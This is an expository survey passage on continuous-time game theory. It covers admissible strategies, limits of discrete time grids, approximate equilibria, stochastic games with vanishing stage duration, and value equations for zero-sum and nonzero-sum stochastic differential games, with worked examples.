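Banning every strategy that can produce non-measurable behaviour would remove both Ben's plan and Adele's, while banning only those that always produce it would remove neither. Kamada and Rao therefore proceed in two steps. They call a strategy quantitative if the player's behaviour is measurable against all traceable and frictional strategies of the rivals, and calculable if it is measurable whenever the rivals use quantitative strategies. Ben's plan is calculable, but Adele's is not.

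If all players use calculable strategies, everyone's behaviour is measurable. Until somebody moves, each player's rivals behave as if they were following the plan "never move", which is quantitative, so behaviour is measurable up to the first move. The same argument applies to the second move and to each later one. No larger set of traceable and frictional strategies that includes all the quantitative ones guarantees measurable behaviour.

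A modeller could instead allow non-measurable behaviour and assign it a payoff. Kamada and Rao show that the choice of payoff can determine the result. If the payoff is low enough, players can threaten each other with non-measurable behaviour and, under some conditions, sustain any conduct.

### Planning one inspection at a time

Eilat and colleagues avoid inertia in their game of costly inspections by changing what a strategy specifies. For each history, which is a list of past inspections, a strategy gives a probability distribution over the time of the player's next inspection. That time must be later than the time the history has reached, and the player may never inspect again.

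Each player draws a time to inspect, and the earlier inspection takes place. If it does not reveal the prize, both players add it to the history and draw again. If infinitely many inspections accumulate before time 1, they form a history that reaches time 1, and the players draw again from there. Every pair of strategies therefore determines exactly one probability distribution over courses of play.

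One player can inspect at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and again at 1½, 1⅔, 1¾ and so on. Frictionality rules this out. Whether inertial strategies can produce it depends on the definition. Eilat and colleagues say they cannot, but Kamada and Rao's version allows moves to crowd together before a date, because the pauses can shrink as the date approaches.

The follower's plan has no exact counterpart in continuous time, because there is no first moment after the last inspection. But a follower can respond at a hazard rate of 365 per year, so that the delay averages one day and has no minimum. If two followers each wait for the other to begin, neither ever inspects.

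### Restrictions and rules

Inertia also excludes the variant of the follower's plan in which Adele responds only to Ben, solely because Ben might have the same plan. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in a position, but they do not forbid a plan because of what the opponent may be planning. Alós-Ferrer and Kern doubt that a game with such a restriction is still an extensive form, and suspect it may only be a strategic form with some strategies removed.

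The objection applies more strongly to some excluded plans than to others. The just-once plan has no outcome even when Adele plays alone, so one can reject it without mentioning Ben. One can also reject the original follower's plan without mentioning him, because "someone" in that plan includes Adele herself, so if she plays alone she can start at any time and still comply. Inertia, traceability and frictionality also apply to each strategy separately, so Adele can check whether her plan is admissible without knowing which plan Ben has chosen.

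Other conditions do depend on the rivals. Whether a strategy is calculable depends on what happens against a particular class of opposing strategies. The dependence is even clearer for the refinery, which responds to every delivery from the well and so could move infinitely often if the well did. Kamada and Rao therefore require the refinery to move finitely often only if the well does. They can make this concession to one player because the well is restricted, but if every player had it, some combinations of strategies would fit several paths.

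One way to answer the objection is to find an extensive form whose complete set of strategies is the restricted set. Alós-Ferrer and Kern do this for a class of strategies that specify an action at each instant and a separate response to what the others do at that instant. These strategies correspond exactly to the unrestricted strategies of the action-reaction framework, apart from differences that never affect what the players do.

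They also show that a later version of inertia, which Bergin published in 2006, does not fit into their framework. Suppose Adele, playing alone, plans to switch from 0 to 1 at time 42, and to stay with 0 if she fails to switch. Bergin's conditions do not allow this plan, because if her strategy prescribes 1 at time 42, it must also prescribe 1 for a short time afterwards, even after a history in which she did not switch. What she may plan to do just after 42 therefore depends on what she had planned for 42, and not only on what has happened. Inertia in Kawamori's formulation has the same defect, since the pause applies whatever anyone, including Adele, does in the meantime.

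A pause that can be as short as the player likes is artificial even as a rule of the game, because a firm that needs three days to change its prices cannot decide to need three seconds. The pause is easier to defend as a device for making outcomes definite, but then one should check whether it affects the equilibria. A strategy may be in equilibrium only because the restriction excludes a profitable deviation. Eilat and colleagues check this for their inspection game. They find its symmetric equilibria among inertial strategies that do not depend on the earlier history, and then prove that these remain equilibria when players can deviate to any strategy in the wider class.

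## Continuous time as the limit of finer time grids

If Adele and Ben both use the follower's plan on a time grid, nobody ever plays 1, however fine the grid is. One could therefore define the plan's outcome in continuous time as the limit of its outcomes on finer and finer grids, so nobody would play 1 there either.

Simon and Stinchcombe made a general method of this idea. It raises three questions:

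- If players follow the same strategies on finer and finer grids, does play approach a single outcome?
- If the strategies are in equilibrium on each grid, do they approach an equilibrium of the continuous-time game?
- Does every equilibrium of the continuous-time game have equilibria on fine grids that come close to it?

### Outcomes on finer grids

Suppose Ben enters a market at time 3 and Adele plans to follow him as soon as she can. On a grid, she enters at the next date after 3. As the steps shrink, her entry date approaches 3, so in the limit both enter at time 3. Ben still entered first, which may affect their profits, but an ordinary path cannot represent this order because it has only one action per player at each instant. Simon and Stinchcombe therefore use a larger set of histories, in which players can move one after another at a single instant.

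Some plans have no limit as the grid gets finer. Stinchcombe (2013), in *Continuous Time Game Theory*, gives an example with one player, who moves along a line for one unit of time at a speed of at most 1 in either direction. The player's reward at each instant is the square of the speed minus the square of the distance from the starting point, so the player does best by moving fast while staying near the starting point. On a grid with steps of length Δ, the best plan reverses direction at every date and earns 1 − Δ²/2, which is 0.99995 with a hundred steps. On finer grids the reversals become more frequent, a behaviour known as chattering, and the directions do not converge. No plan in continuous time earns 1, because the player would have to move at full speed all the time without ever leaving the starting point.

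Simon and Stinchcombe exclude such cases with three conditions on each player's strategy, which Kamada and Rao describe:

- In any finite period, there is an upper bound on how often the strategy can make the player move.
- If nobody else moves again, exactly one continuation fits the strategy, and the player moves only finitely often in any finite period.
- If two histories contain the same moves, but at slightly later times in one of them, the strategy prescribes the same action after both.

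According to Kamada and Rao, every combination of strategies has exactly one outcome even without the condition on slightly later moves, which only serves to connect the outcome with the grids. To see why it is needed, suppose Ben plans to cut his price at noon, or as soon after noon as he can. Adele plans to match the cut if he makes it by noon, and otherwise to do nothing. On grids that include noon, Ben cuts at noon and Adele matches him. On grids that skip noon, he cuts a moment later and she does nothing. The outcome in the limit therefore depends on which grids one uses. The condition rules out Adele's plan, but it would allow a plan to match only cuts made before noon, since she would then do nothing on either kind of grid.

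When all strategies satisfy the conditions, play converges to the same limit along every sequence of ever finer grids. Simon and Stinchcombe define this limit as the outcome in continuous time.

The woodcutters do not fit into this framework because the number of times they cut the forest in a year has no upper bound, and they stop cooperating for good if somebody cuts at even slightly the wrong moment. Kamada and Rao do not regard the missing link to grids as a defect. They argue that games in discrete and continuous time are different models that may have different implications, and that it is unclear in advance which is more plausible. This is reasonable if people can act at any instant, but less convincing if continuous time only stands in for frequent decisions, since one then needs some assurance that the substitution does not distort the results.

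### Equilibria that survive only approximately

Simon and Stinchcombe's guarantee applies to approximate equilibria. Strategies form an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating, at the start or in any subgame.

Suppose that, as the time grid gets finer, the players' strategies converge to a continuous-time strategy profile in a sense that Simon and Stinchcombe define. If the strategies on each grid form an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, and ε goes to zero as the time steps shrink, then the continuous-time profile is an exact equilibrium.

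Conversely, for any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the continuous-time game and any ε > 0, under weak conditions every sufficiently fine grid has an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium within ε of the continuous-time one. But the grid may have no exact equilibrium near it.

Simon and Stinchcombe apply the framework to variants of a preemption model, to a patent race and to a class of repeated games. Preemption models often concern adopting a new technology, and a simple adoption game shows how the two theorems work.

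Two firms can each adopt a technology once. Each earns 10 million dollars a year if neither has adopted it and 11 million if both have. If only one has, that firm earns 16 million and the other earns 5 million. Adoption therefore raises a firm's own profit by 6 million a year, whatever the rival does, and lowers the rival's profit by 5 million. After t years the technology costs 60 · exp(−0.15t) million dollars, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm that delays adoption briefly saves money at a yearly rate of 20 percent of the current cost, because the cost falls at a rate of 15 percent a year and the firm earns 5 percent interest on the money it hasn't yet spent.

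A firm that takes its rival's behaviour as given adopts when the saving from delay falls to 6 million a year. The technology then costs 30 million, which happens after 4.6 years. The two firms together would do better to wait until the saving falls to 1 million a year, because joint adoption raises each firm's profit by only 1 million. The cost is then 5 million, after 16.6 years. If both firms adopt at time T, each is worth

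200 + 20 · exp(−0.05T) − 60 · exp(−0.2T)

million dollars today. That is 192 million if they adopt after 4.6 years and 207 million if they adopt after 16.6 years. If they never adopt, each is worth 200 million.

In continuous time, the firms can wait for the better date. Each plans to adopt at 16.6 years, or immediately if the other adopts first, but if the other adopts before 4.6 years, the best reply is to wait until 4.6 years. A firm that adopts between those two dates never has the technology to itself, so it only brings joint adoption forward and makes itself worse off. These plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

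If the firms can act once a day, a firm that adopts one day before the agreed date has the technology to itself for that day. It gains profit at a rate of 6 million dollars a year and forgoes savings at a rate of 1 million a year, for a net gain of about 13,700 dollars. Both firms can work this out, so they cannot agree on that date. The same calculation rules out each earlier date, back to the point where the savings from waiting another day equal the profit from adopting a day early. In every exact equilibrium in pure strategies, both firms adopt after about 4.6 years.

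A finer grid does not change this. If the firms can act every second, jumping ahead by one second gains a firm only about 16 cents, but that is enough for the agreement to unravel as before. The exact equilibria on the grids therefore approach adoption after 4.6 years, which is also an equilibrium in continuous time, as the theorem requires. Only approximate equilibria are close to adoption after 16.6 years, with an ε of 13,700 dollars on the daily grid and 16 cents on the grid of seconds.

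In continuous time, joint adoption at any date between 4.6 and 16.6 years is an equilibrium. Stinchcombe finds a similar range in a more general adoption model and uses a dominance argument to select the last date in that range. If both firms respond at once to each other's adoption, a firm that waits for the date that is best for both never does worse than one that plans to adopt sooner.

The continuous-time model and the exact equilibria on the grid therefore differ by about 15 million dollars per firm, because a firm would break an agreement for 16 cents on the grid but not in continuous time. It is hard to believe that real firms would do this, so the continuous-time answer seems more sensible in that respect. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) reports large gaps between how people in the laboratory play a simple timing game in discrete time and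 in continuous time.

### Games with fewer strategies

Fudenberg and Levine (1986), in *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy spaces. A time grid, for example, makes the strategy space smaller by letting players change actions only at the grid's dates.

An equilibrium of the continuous-time game yields an approximate equilibrium on a fine grid if payoffs barely change when players replace their strategies with nearby strategies on the grid. Any deviation on the grid is also available in continuous time, where it gains nothing, so it can gain only a little on the grid. The opposite direction requires that for every profitable deviation in continuous time, the grid offers one that gains nearly as much. For example, if a prize goes to anyone who acts at exactly noon,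 strategies that ignore the prize can be an equilibrium on every grid that skips noon, even though acting at noon would be profitable in continuous time.

Rapsch points out that Fudenberg and Levine do not consider instantaneous reactions when they approximate continuous-time games with grids. The adoption game depends on such reactions. On each grid, the second firm follows one step after the first. In the limit, the two firms move in order at a single instant, which the original paths cannot represent.

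### A grid with infinitely small steps

Stinchcombe later replaced the sequence of grids with a single grid whose steps are infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. One can construct such numbers from sequences of ordinary numbers. The constant sequence 0.001, 0.001, … represents the ordinary number 0.001, while the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents an infinitesimal, because its terms are all positive and eventually fall below any ordinary positive number. An infinitesimal therefore preserves information about how a sequence approaches zero, which is lost in an ordinary limit.

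Let N be an infinite whole number of this kind, and let the dates be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. As on an ordinary grid, every combination of strategies leads to one outcome. One rounds off the infinitesimals to return to ordinary time.

Stinchcombe uses a prisoner's dilemma to show that payoffs can depend heavily on whether the equilibrium is exact. Two players can each stay silent or confess at every date. They each earn 3 per unit of time while both stay silent and nothing while both confess. If only one confesses, that player earns 4 and the other loses 1. In an exact equilibrium they earn nothing, because both confess at the last date, therefore also at the date before it, and so on back to the start. They can each earn 3 per unit of time in an approximate equilibrium, where both plan to stay silent until someone confesses and to confess from then on. Confessing first gains a player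 only 1 per unit of time for one infinitesimal step, so these plans form an equilibrium up to an infinitesimal.

The drawback is that approximate equilibrium allows almost any outcome. In this game it allows every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least zero, which is close to what Bergin and MacLeod found with limits of inertial strategies. In a pricing game, it allows two identical firms to charge the monopoly price throughout, even though a single round of price competition would drive the price down to cost.

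Stinchcombe reports that if the path of an equilibrium on the infinitesimal grid lies infinitesimally close to an ordinary path, the ordinary path is an equilibrium of the original continuous-time game. When players need to randomise, no ordinary path is that close, so the equilibrium cannot be rounded to a continuous-time one in this way.

### Why mixed strategies resist the method

Suppose Adele and Ben repeat, at every date, the guessing game in which she picks the card herself. In the only equilibrium outcome, both choose black or red with equal odds each time. On the infinitesimal grid, Adele picks black for half of every interval of time, however short. No ordinary path can do this if the time she spends picking black can be measured. By a theorem of Lebesgue, the share of black in shorter and shorter intervals around a typical instant would then approach either 0 or 1.

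This is another case of chattering, but bounding the number of moves would not solve the problem because it would exclude the only equilibrium outcome. Simon and Stinchcombe restrict their 1989 framework to pure strategies. Rosu calls the framework intuitive but very hard to work with, especially for mixed strategies.

Each player in a timing game moves only once, which rules out chattering, but taking the limit creates another problem. Suppose two firms each enter a market with probability 1/2 at every date until one of them has entered. At any given date, both enter with probability 1/4 and at least one enters with probability 3/4, so they end up entering together with probability 1/3, whatever the length of the steps. As the steps shrink, each firm's planned entry date converges to time zero with probability 1. A limit that records only these dates therefore has both firms entering together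 at time zero with probability 1 instead of 1/3. To preserve the original probability, the limit must include more than a distribution over dates. Steg has proved a convergence theorem for preemption games.

### Short stages in games with chance

Randomisation causes less trouble when one studies only the value of a game. In 2013 Abraham Neyman introduced a family of stochastic games with short stages. In a stochastic game, the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the players' actions. Neyman starts with a game whose stages have length 1 and lets the players act at times 0, h, 2h and so on instead. In the version that *Operator approach to values of stochastic games with varying stage duration* (2015) describes, a stage of length h has h times the payoff of a full stage and h times the chance of each change of state. Neyman then studies how the value of the discounted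 game changes as h tends to zero.

For example, suppose a smuggler earns 1 million dollars a year until a patrol catches him. In each stage he takes one of two routes, and the patrol watches one of them. If they choose the same route in a stage that lasts h years, the patrol catches him with probability h. Both do best to randomise evenly, so he faces a probability of h/2 per stage. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the value V of his position, in millions of dollars, satisfies

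V = h + (1 − 0.05h)(1 − h/2)V,

which gives V = 1/(0.55 − 0.025h). With stages of a year he can expect 1.905 million, with stages of a month 1.825 million, and in the limit 1.818 million. His choice of route chatters just as in the guessing game. But his earnings depend on the routes only through the average rate of capture, which is one half per year whatever the stage length.

*Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) extends this to stages of unequal length and to more general ways of adding up payoffs over time. As the longest stage shrinks to zero, the value converges to the viscosity solution (a type of solution that can have kinks) of a differential equation, even if neither player can observe the state. If the players see public signals about the state, it is less obvious how to define shortening the stages. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games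 with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) considers two definitions, and only the less natural one agrees with games in which players observe the state directly.

*On Discrete-Time Approximations to Infinite Horizon Differential Games* (2021) gives a related result for players who steer a state continuously but are not direct opponents, as with the fishing firms but without the noise. The result concerns Markov strategies, in which a player's action depends only on the current state. Under regularity conditions, an equilibrium in these strategies on a grid with small steps is an ε-equilibrium of the continuous-time game.

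### Free-riding in experiments

Markov strategies are popular in continuous time partly because they avoid the problem of instant reactions to a rival's moves. But they prevent players from rewarding or punishing each other, which can make a continuous-time model's predictions needlessly pessimistic. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) uses fine grids to separate the two effects.

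In their game, several players repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and nobody knows which. Its payoffs consist of a drift, Brownian noise and occasional lump sums. A good option has a higher drift, more frequent lump sums, or both. All players see all the results, so they share a belief p, the probability that the risky option is good.

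Hörner and colleagues give a numerical example with five players. The safe option yields 1 per unit of time, and the risky one yields 1.6 on average if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. A player who cared only about immediate payoffs would give up the risky option once p, the probability that it is good, fell below 0.54. A patient player experimenting alone would continue down to 0.45, because the results may be good news. Since five players can share the results, it is efficient for all of them to continue down to 0.27.

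In the symmetric equilibrium in Markov strategies, the players stop using the risky option at 0.40, and between 0.40 and 0.53 they use it only part of the time. Each player alone bears the burden of their own experiments, but everyone learns from the results, so each would rather let the others experiment. No equilibrium in Markov strategies is efficient.

To test whether continuous time causes the inefficiency, Hörner and colleagues let players change their actions only at the dates 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, while payoffs and information still arrive between those dates. On this grid, players can also condition their actions on what others have done. If the Brownian part of the payoffs contains any information about the risky option, the best equilibrium approaches full efficiency as Δ shrinks to zero. The inefficiency therefore comes from the restriction to Markov strategies.

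The threat of punishment sustains the equilibrium. Everyone uses the risky option as long as p stays above a threshold close to 0.27. If a player switches to the safe option too early, everyone stops experimenting, except at very optimistic beliefs, until a public random draw ends the punishment. A player who switches for one period gains an amount proportional to Δ. But Brownian noise moves the belief by an amount of order √Δ, which is much larger, so there is a good chance that the belief rises a little and makes further experiments worthwhile. A player who has triggered the punishment misses out on them. In the proof, this loss is of order Δ^(3/4). If Δ is one ten-thousandth, Δ^(3/4) is ten times as large as Δ, and the ratio grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

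If only the lump sums are informative, the threat is weaker. Close to the threshold, everyone will stop unless a lump sum arrives in the next period, whether or not someone has deviated. The punishment therefore matters only if a lump sum arrives, and the chance of that is proportional to Δ. After a lump sum, the players may also be so optimistic that they would rather experiment than punish anyone. In a version of the example with uninformative noise, experimentation stops at 0.399 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.450 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and an efficient threshold of 0.270. If a single lump sum proves that the option is good, in the limit players do not experiment below the threshold of a player acting alone.

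Earlier work on the version with lump sums found equilibria in which players switch between the options infinitely often. Hörner and colleagues say these equilibria have no counterpart in discrete time. In their own grid, they hold actions fixed for equal periods while information flows continuously, which they consider natural, but they warn that dividing time differently could lead to different predictions, even in the limit.

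## Stochastic differential games and their value equations

In a stochastic differential game, actions matter mainly through their accumulated effect on a randomly moving state, such as a fish stock, so a second's delay changes little. In a preemption game, the same delay can decide who enters a market first. One can therefore often calculate the value of a stochastic differential game at each moment without first describing every possible reaction. If one player's gain is the other's loss, this value solves a single differential equation. Otherwise each player has a separate equation, and proving that the equations have a solution is much harder.

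### Steering a random state

At every instant, Adele chooses an action u and Ben chooses an action v. The state X follows

dX = b(X, u, v) dt + σ(X, u, v) dW.

The drift b and the volatility σ can now depend on the current state and on both players' actions. For the fishing firms, b is rX − u − v and the volatility is proportional to the fish stock, so their catches affect only the drift. An investor who chooses how much of a risky asset to hold also affects the volatility.

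Adele pays Ben f(X, u, v) per unit of time until a fixed date T, and then a final amount g(X_T). These are the running payoff and the final payoff, and either can be negative. If the state is x at time t, the expected total from then on is

J = E[ ∫ f(X, u, v) ds + g(X_T) ],

where the integral runs from t to T. Adele wants J to be small and Ben wants it to be large.

The first differential games had no noise, and many were about pursuit. Rufus Isaacs, who published the first textbook on them in 1965, studied the "homicidal chauffeur" game, in which the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slower, more agile pedestrian. Varaiya, Roxin, and Elliott and Kalton introduced nonanticipative strategies for these noiseless games, as Cardaliaguet and Rainer recount in *Pathwise strategies for stochastic differential games* (2018). A player using such a strategy can respond to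 a rival's past actions but not to future ones. Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis adapted the idea to games with noise in *On the Existence of Value Functions of Two-Player, Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (1989).

### Upper and lower value

What the game is worth may depend on who has to commit first. Cardaliaguet and Rainer define an upper value V⁺ and a lower value V⁻,

V⁺(t, x) = inf_α sup_β J and V⁻(t, x) = sup_β inf_α J,

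where α and β are nonanticipative strategies for Adele and Ben that react with a short delay. (One can read "inf" and "sup" as minimum and maximum, except that players may only be able to get arbitrarily close to them.) In the upper value, Adele commits to α, and Ben chooses β knowing α, so he can predict her next action. In the lower value, Ben commits first. Committing first never helps in a zero-sum game, so V⁻ is at most V⁺. If they are equal, the game has a value.

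A single short step leads to an equation for V⁺. Suppose Adele fixes an action u for a short time h, and Ben chooses v knowing u. They then continue from the new state, so approximately

V(t, x) = min_u max_v { f(x, u, v) h + E[V(t + h, X_{t+h})] }.

To work out the expectation, expand V around the starting point, with subscripts for partial derivatives. The passage of time contributes V_t h. The average change in the state is bh, which contributes b V_x h. For a smooth path one could ignore the squared change in the state, but here its average is σ²h, which is of the same order as h, so the curvature contributes ½σ²V_xx h. Subtracting V(t, x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

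V_t + min_u max_v { b V_x + ½σ²V_xx + f } = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs equation for the upper value. The equation for the lower value has max_v min_u instead. The Isaacs condition requires both orders to give the same number at every time and state, for any values substituted for V_x and V_xx. The two equations are then the same, and if that equation has only one solution, the game has a value.

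The condition holds, for example, if b, σ² and f are each the sum of a part that depends on u and a part that depends on v. Ben's best action then doesn't depend on Adele's action at that instant, nor does hers depend on his, so neither gains from seeing the other's choice.

### A game with an explicit solution

Suppose the state follows dX = (u + v) dt + σ dW with constant σ, where Adele chooses u and Ben chooses v. Adele pays X² + u² − 2v² per unit of time, with no final payment. She wants to keep the state near zero, and Ben wants to drive it away. Both are penalized for pushing, and the penalty for a push of the same size is twice as large for Ben.

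The bracket in the equation is (u + v)V_x + ½σ²V_xx + x² + u² − 2v². Adele's best action is u = −V_x/2 and Ben's is v = V_x/4. Substituting these gives

V_t + x² − V_x²/8 + ½σ²V_xx = 0.

Try a solution of the form V = p(t)x² + q(t). The terms in x² give p′ = p²/2 − 1, the others give q′ = −σ²p, and both p and q must be zero at T. The solution is

p(t) = √2 tanh((T − t)/√2) and q(t) = 2σ² ln cosh((T − t)/√2).

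With T = 1, the value at the start is about 0.861x² + 0.463σ². If Adele were alone, the coefficient of x² would be 0.762.

The optimal controls are u = −pX for Adele and v = pX/2 for Ben. If the state is 1 at the start, she pushes it down at a rate of 0.861 and he pushes it up at a rate of 0.431. Both push less hard as T approaches, since there is less time to benefit from the effort. The noise adds q to what Adele expects to pay, but it doesn't appear in either rule.

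To check that these controls are optimal, one can rewrite the expected payment for any other controls as

V + E[ ∫ (u + pX)² − 2(v − pX/2)² ds ].

If Adele follows her rule, the first square is zero and Ben cannot get more than V. If Ben follows his, the second square is zero and Adele cannot pay less than V. Such a pair of controls is called a saddle point.

The result requires a large enough penalty on Ben's pushing. If the penalty were v²/2 instead of 2v², p would be tan(T − t), which grows without bound as the time remaining approaches π/2. General existence theorems often rule out this unbounded growth by restricting players to bounded sets of actions.

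### Value functions with kinks

The derivation assumed that V has a slope and a curvature everywhere, but many value functions have kinks. Suppose there is no noise and Adele plays alone. She moves along a line at a speed of at most 1, and her loss is her distance from zero at date T. Starting from x at date t, she loses nothing if she can reach zero in time, and otherwise she loses |x| − (T − t). V therefore has kinks where |x| = T − t. Everywhere else it satisfies the equation, which here is V_t − |V_x| = 0.

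The function |x| − (T − t), used for every x, also satisfies the equation except at one kink, x = 0, and also matches the final payment. But it cannot be the value, because it would mean that Adele, starting from x = 0 before time T, finishes at a negative distance from zero.

A continuous function V is a viscosity solution if it meets two conditions at every point, including its kinks. If a smooth function φ touches V at the point and lies on or above V nearby, then the left-hand side of the equation, with φ in place of V, must be at least zero there. If φ touches V from below, the left-hand side must be at most zero. Where V is smooth, the two conditions together are equivalent to the equation.

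The true value passes this test. The false solution fails because the function φ = −(T − t) touches it from below at x = 0, where φ_t − |φ_x| = 1 > 0.

Buckdahn and Li, in *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs Equations*, credit Fleming and Souganidis with the first rigorous study of zero-sum stochastic differential games. Fleming and Souganidis justified the one-step argument for both values by proving a dynamic programming principle. They also proved that each value is the unique viscosity solution of its equation, and that the two values coincide under the Isaacs condition. In *Stochastic Perron's method and elementary strategies for zero-sum differential games*, Sîrbu (2013) reaches the same conclusion when both players use feedback strategies, which respond to the state.

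A game can have a value without having a saddle point, because the players may be able to approach the value but not attain it. *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation* (2012) treats the existence of a value and the existence of a saddle point as separate problems. If the players control only the drift, a saddle point exists under mild conditions.

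### When the Isaacs condition fails

Suppose Adele chooses u and Ben chooses v, each either −1 or 1, and she pays (u − v)² per unit of time, which is 4 while their choices differ and zero while they match. The state plays no role, so the equation for the upper value reduces to V_t + min_u max_v (u − v)² = 0. Ben can choose the opposite of whatever Adele chooses, so the minimum of the maximum is 4 and the upper value at the start is 4T. The lower value is zero because there Adele can match whatever Ben chooses.

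This is the guessing game played at every instant, and the remedy is again to randomise. If Adele chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, she pays 2 per unit of time on average whatever Ben does. Ben can guarantee the same average by randomising likewise, so the value is 2T.

Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2014) prove a general version in *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition*. They divide the time up to T into short intervals. In each interval the players randomise independently, and each learns the result of the other's randomisation only when the interval ends. As the longest interval shrinks to zero, the upper and lower values converge to the same function. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) had already treated games without noise.

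This function is the unique viscosity solution of an equation in which the players choose probability distributions over actions and the bracketed expression is replaced by its average under those distributions. The average is linear in each player's probabilities, so the minimum and maximum can be taken in either order and the Isaacs condition holds automatically. The players still switch actions rapidly, but only the averages enter the equation.

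Besides the Isaacs condition, the usual value equation assumes a limit on the volatility a player can choose. *A probabilistic representation for the value of zero-sum differential games* (Gensbittel and Rainer, 2018) shows what happens without that limit. In a simple case, Adele is the only player and controls only the volatility of a state X between 0 and 1. She pays ½ − |X − ½| per unit of time, which is ½ in the middle and zero at either end. By choosing an enormous volatility, she can drive the state to one of the ends almost at once, so the value is zero everywhere. The value function therefore has no slope or curvature, and at x = ½ the left-hand side of the usual equation is ½ instead of zero.

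In the two-player version, each player controls the volatility of a separate state. The Isaacs condition fails because, for some curvatures of V, taking the minimum and maximum in one order gives plus infinity and in the other order gives minus infinity. Gensbittel and Rainer prove that the game still has a value, which is the solution of a different equation that restricts the curvature of V. So the Isaacs condition, which is sufficient for a value in the standard setting, is not necessary in general.

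### Payoffs that are not opposed

The fishing firms both lose if the stock collapses, so their game is not zero-sum. We now suppose that Adele and Ben each minimise their own cost, with running costs f₁ and f₂ and final costs g₁ and g₂, and that they control only the drift. We consider a Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies that depend only on the time and the state, like the Markov strategies of the bandit game.

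If V¹ and V² are the two players' expected costs in equilibrium, they satisfy

V¹_t + b(x, u\*, v\*) V¹_x + ½σ²V¹_xx + f₁(x, u\*, v\*) = 0,

V²_t + b(x, u\*, v\*) V²_x + ½σ²V²_xx + f₂(x, u\*, v\*) = 0,

with final values g₁ and g₂. Here u\* minimises b(x, u, v\*)V¹_x + f₁(x, u, v\*), and v\* minimises b(x, u\*, v)V²_x + f₂(x, u\*, v). The slope of V¹ determines what Adele does, which moves the state and so enters Ben's equation, and the reverse. With more players, there is one such equation for each. If the equations have a sufficiently smooth solution, the actions u\* and v\* form a Nash equilibrium.

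For example, let dX = (u + v) dt + σ dW again, but now both players want the state near zero. Adele's running cost is X² + u², Ben's is X² + v², and there are no final costs. By symmetry, each player's expected cost has the form p(t)x² + q(t), and each pushes the state towards zero at the rate pX. The coupled equations reduce to p′ = 3p² − 1, so p = tanh(√3(T − t))/√3. With T = 1, p(0) ≈ 0.542.

If the players instead minimised the sum of their costs, each would push at a rate of 0.964X at the start, and the coefficient of x² in each player's cost would be only 0.482. In equilibrium they push too little, because each free-rides on the other's effort, as in the bandit game.

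According to Andersson, Andersson and Ljung (2026), in *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs*, such explicit solutions exist only for games with a very specific structure, above all linear-quadratic games, in which the drift is linear and the costs are quadratic. With an unlimited horizon, coupled algebraic equations replace the differential equations for p. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows that equilibria in linear feedback strategies then correspond to solutions of these algebraic equations. In the example without noise, the equation is 1 − 3p² = 0, so p is about 0.577.

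### When the coupled equations have a solution

Proofs for a single equation can often use a comparison principle, by which a higher payoff function leads to a higher value. This principle does not hold in general for coupled equations, because in a game a change that directly benefits Adele may lead Ben to react in a way that leaves her worse off overall.

Existence theorems usually assume a generalised Isaacs condition. In *Existence of Nash Equilibrium Points for Markovian Nonzero-sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2013), Hamadène and Mu trace this condition to Avner Friedman. For a given time, state and slope of each player's cost function, Adele and Ben play a one-shot game in which Adele minimises b V¹_x + f₁ and Ben minimises b V²_x + f₂. The condition requires that this game always has a Nash equilibrium, and that the equilibria can be selected so that the minimised quantities vary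 continuously with the slopes.

The other assumptions differ:

- If the state can range over the whole space, Andersson and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a unique solution when the drift, the volatility and the costs are all bounded, along with some further conditions. They call boundedness a very strong condition. The requirements are weaker if the game ends when the state leaves a bounded region.
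- Hamadène and Mu prove that an equilibrium exists up to a fixed date even if the drift grows in proportion to the state. The noise must act in every direction without ever dying out, and the players must not control it.
- In *On the bang-bang type Nash equilibrium point* (2014), an equilibrium exists in a special model although the players jump between extreme actions.
- *N-Player Stochastic Differential Games with Regime Switching and Mean Field Convergence* (2025) finds a unique bounded solution, under certain hypotheses, when the environment also switches at random between several regimes.

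Hamadène, Shi and Wu (2026) extend the existence result to an unlimited horizon in *Multidimensional Infinite-Horizon Markovian Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Continuous Coefficients*. Costs need not be discounted exponentially, and each player's best action can depend on what the other is doing. The equilibrium actions depend only on time and the state. But the model includes a force that pulls the state back towards zero, and the players' influence on the drift must become negligible in the long run. In their example, this influence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t). This is a severe restriction for an economic model, since firms usually don't lose their influence on a market over time. Hamadène, Shi and Wu leave open the case where the minimised quantities jump as the slopes change.

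The fishing game, as written, does not meet the conditions of either theorem by Hamadène and his co-authors, because its noise vanishes as the stock approaches zero. Noise helps in these proofs by smoothing the solution. In *A non-asymptotic approach to monotone stochastic differential games with many players*, Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli (2025) study games in which each player controls a separate state. They know of no result that the coupled equations are well-posed without noise in the individual states. In *Short-time existence and uniqueness for some infinite-dimensional Nash systems*, Redaelli (2024) calls the equations "notoriously hard to study" even with noise, and proves that certain systems with infinitely many equations have a unique solution over a short enough time.

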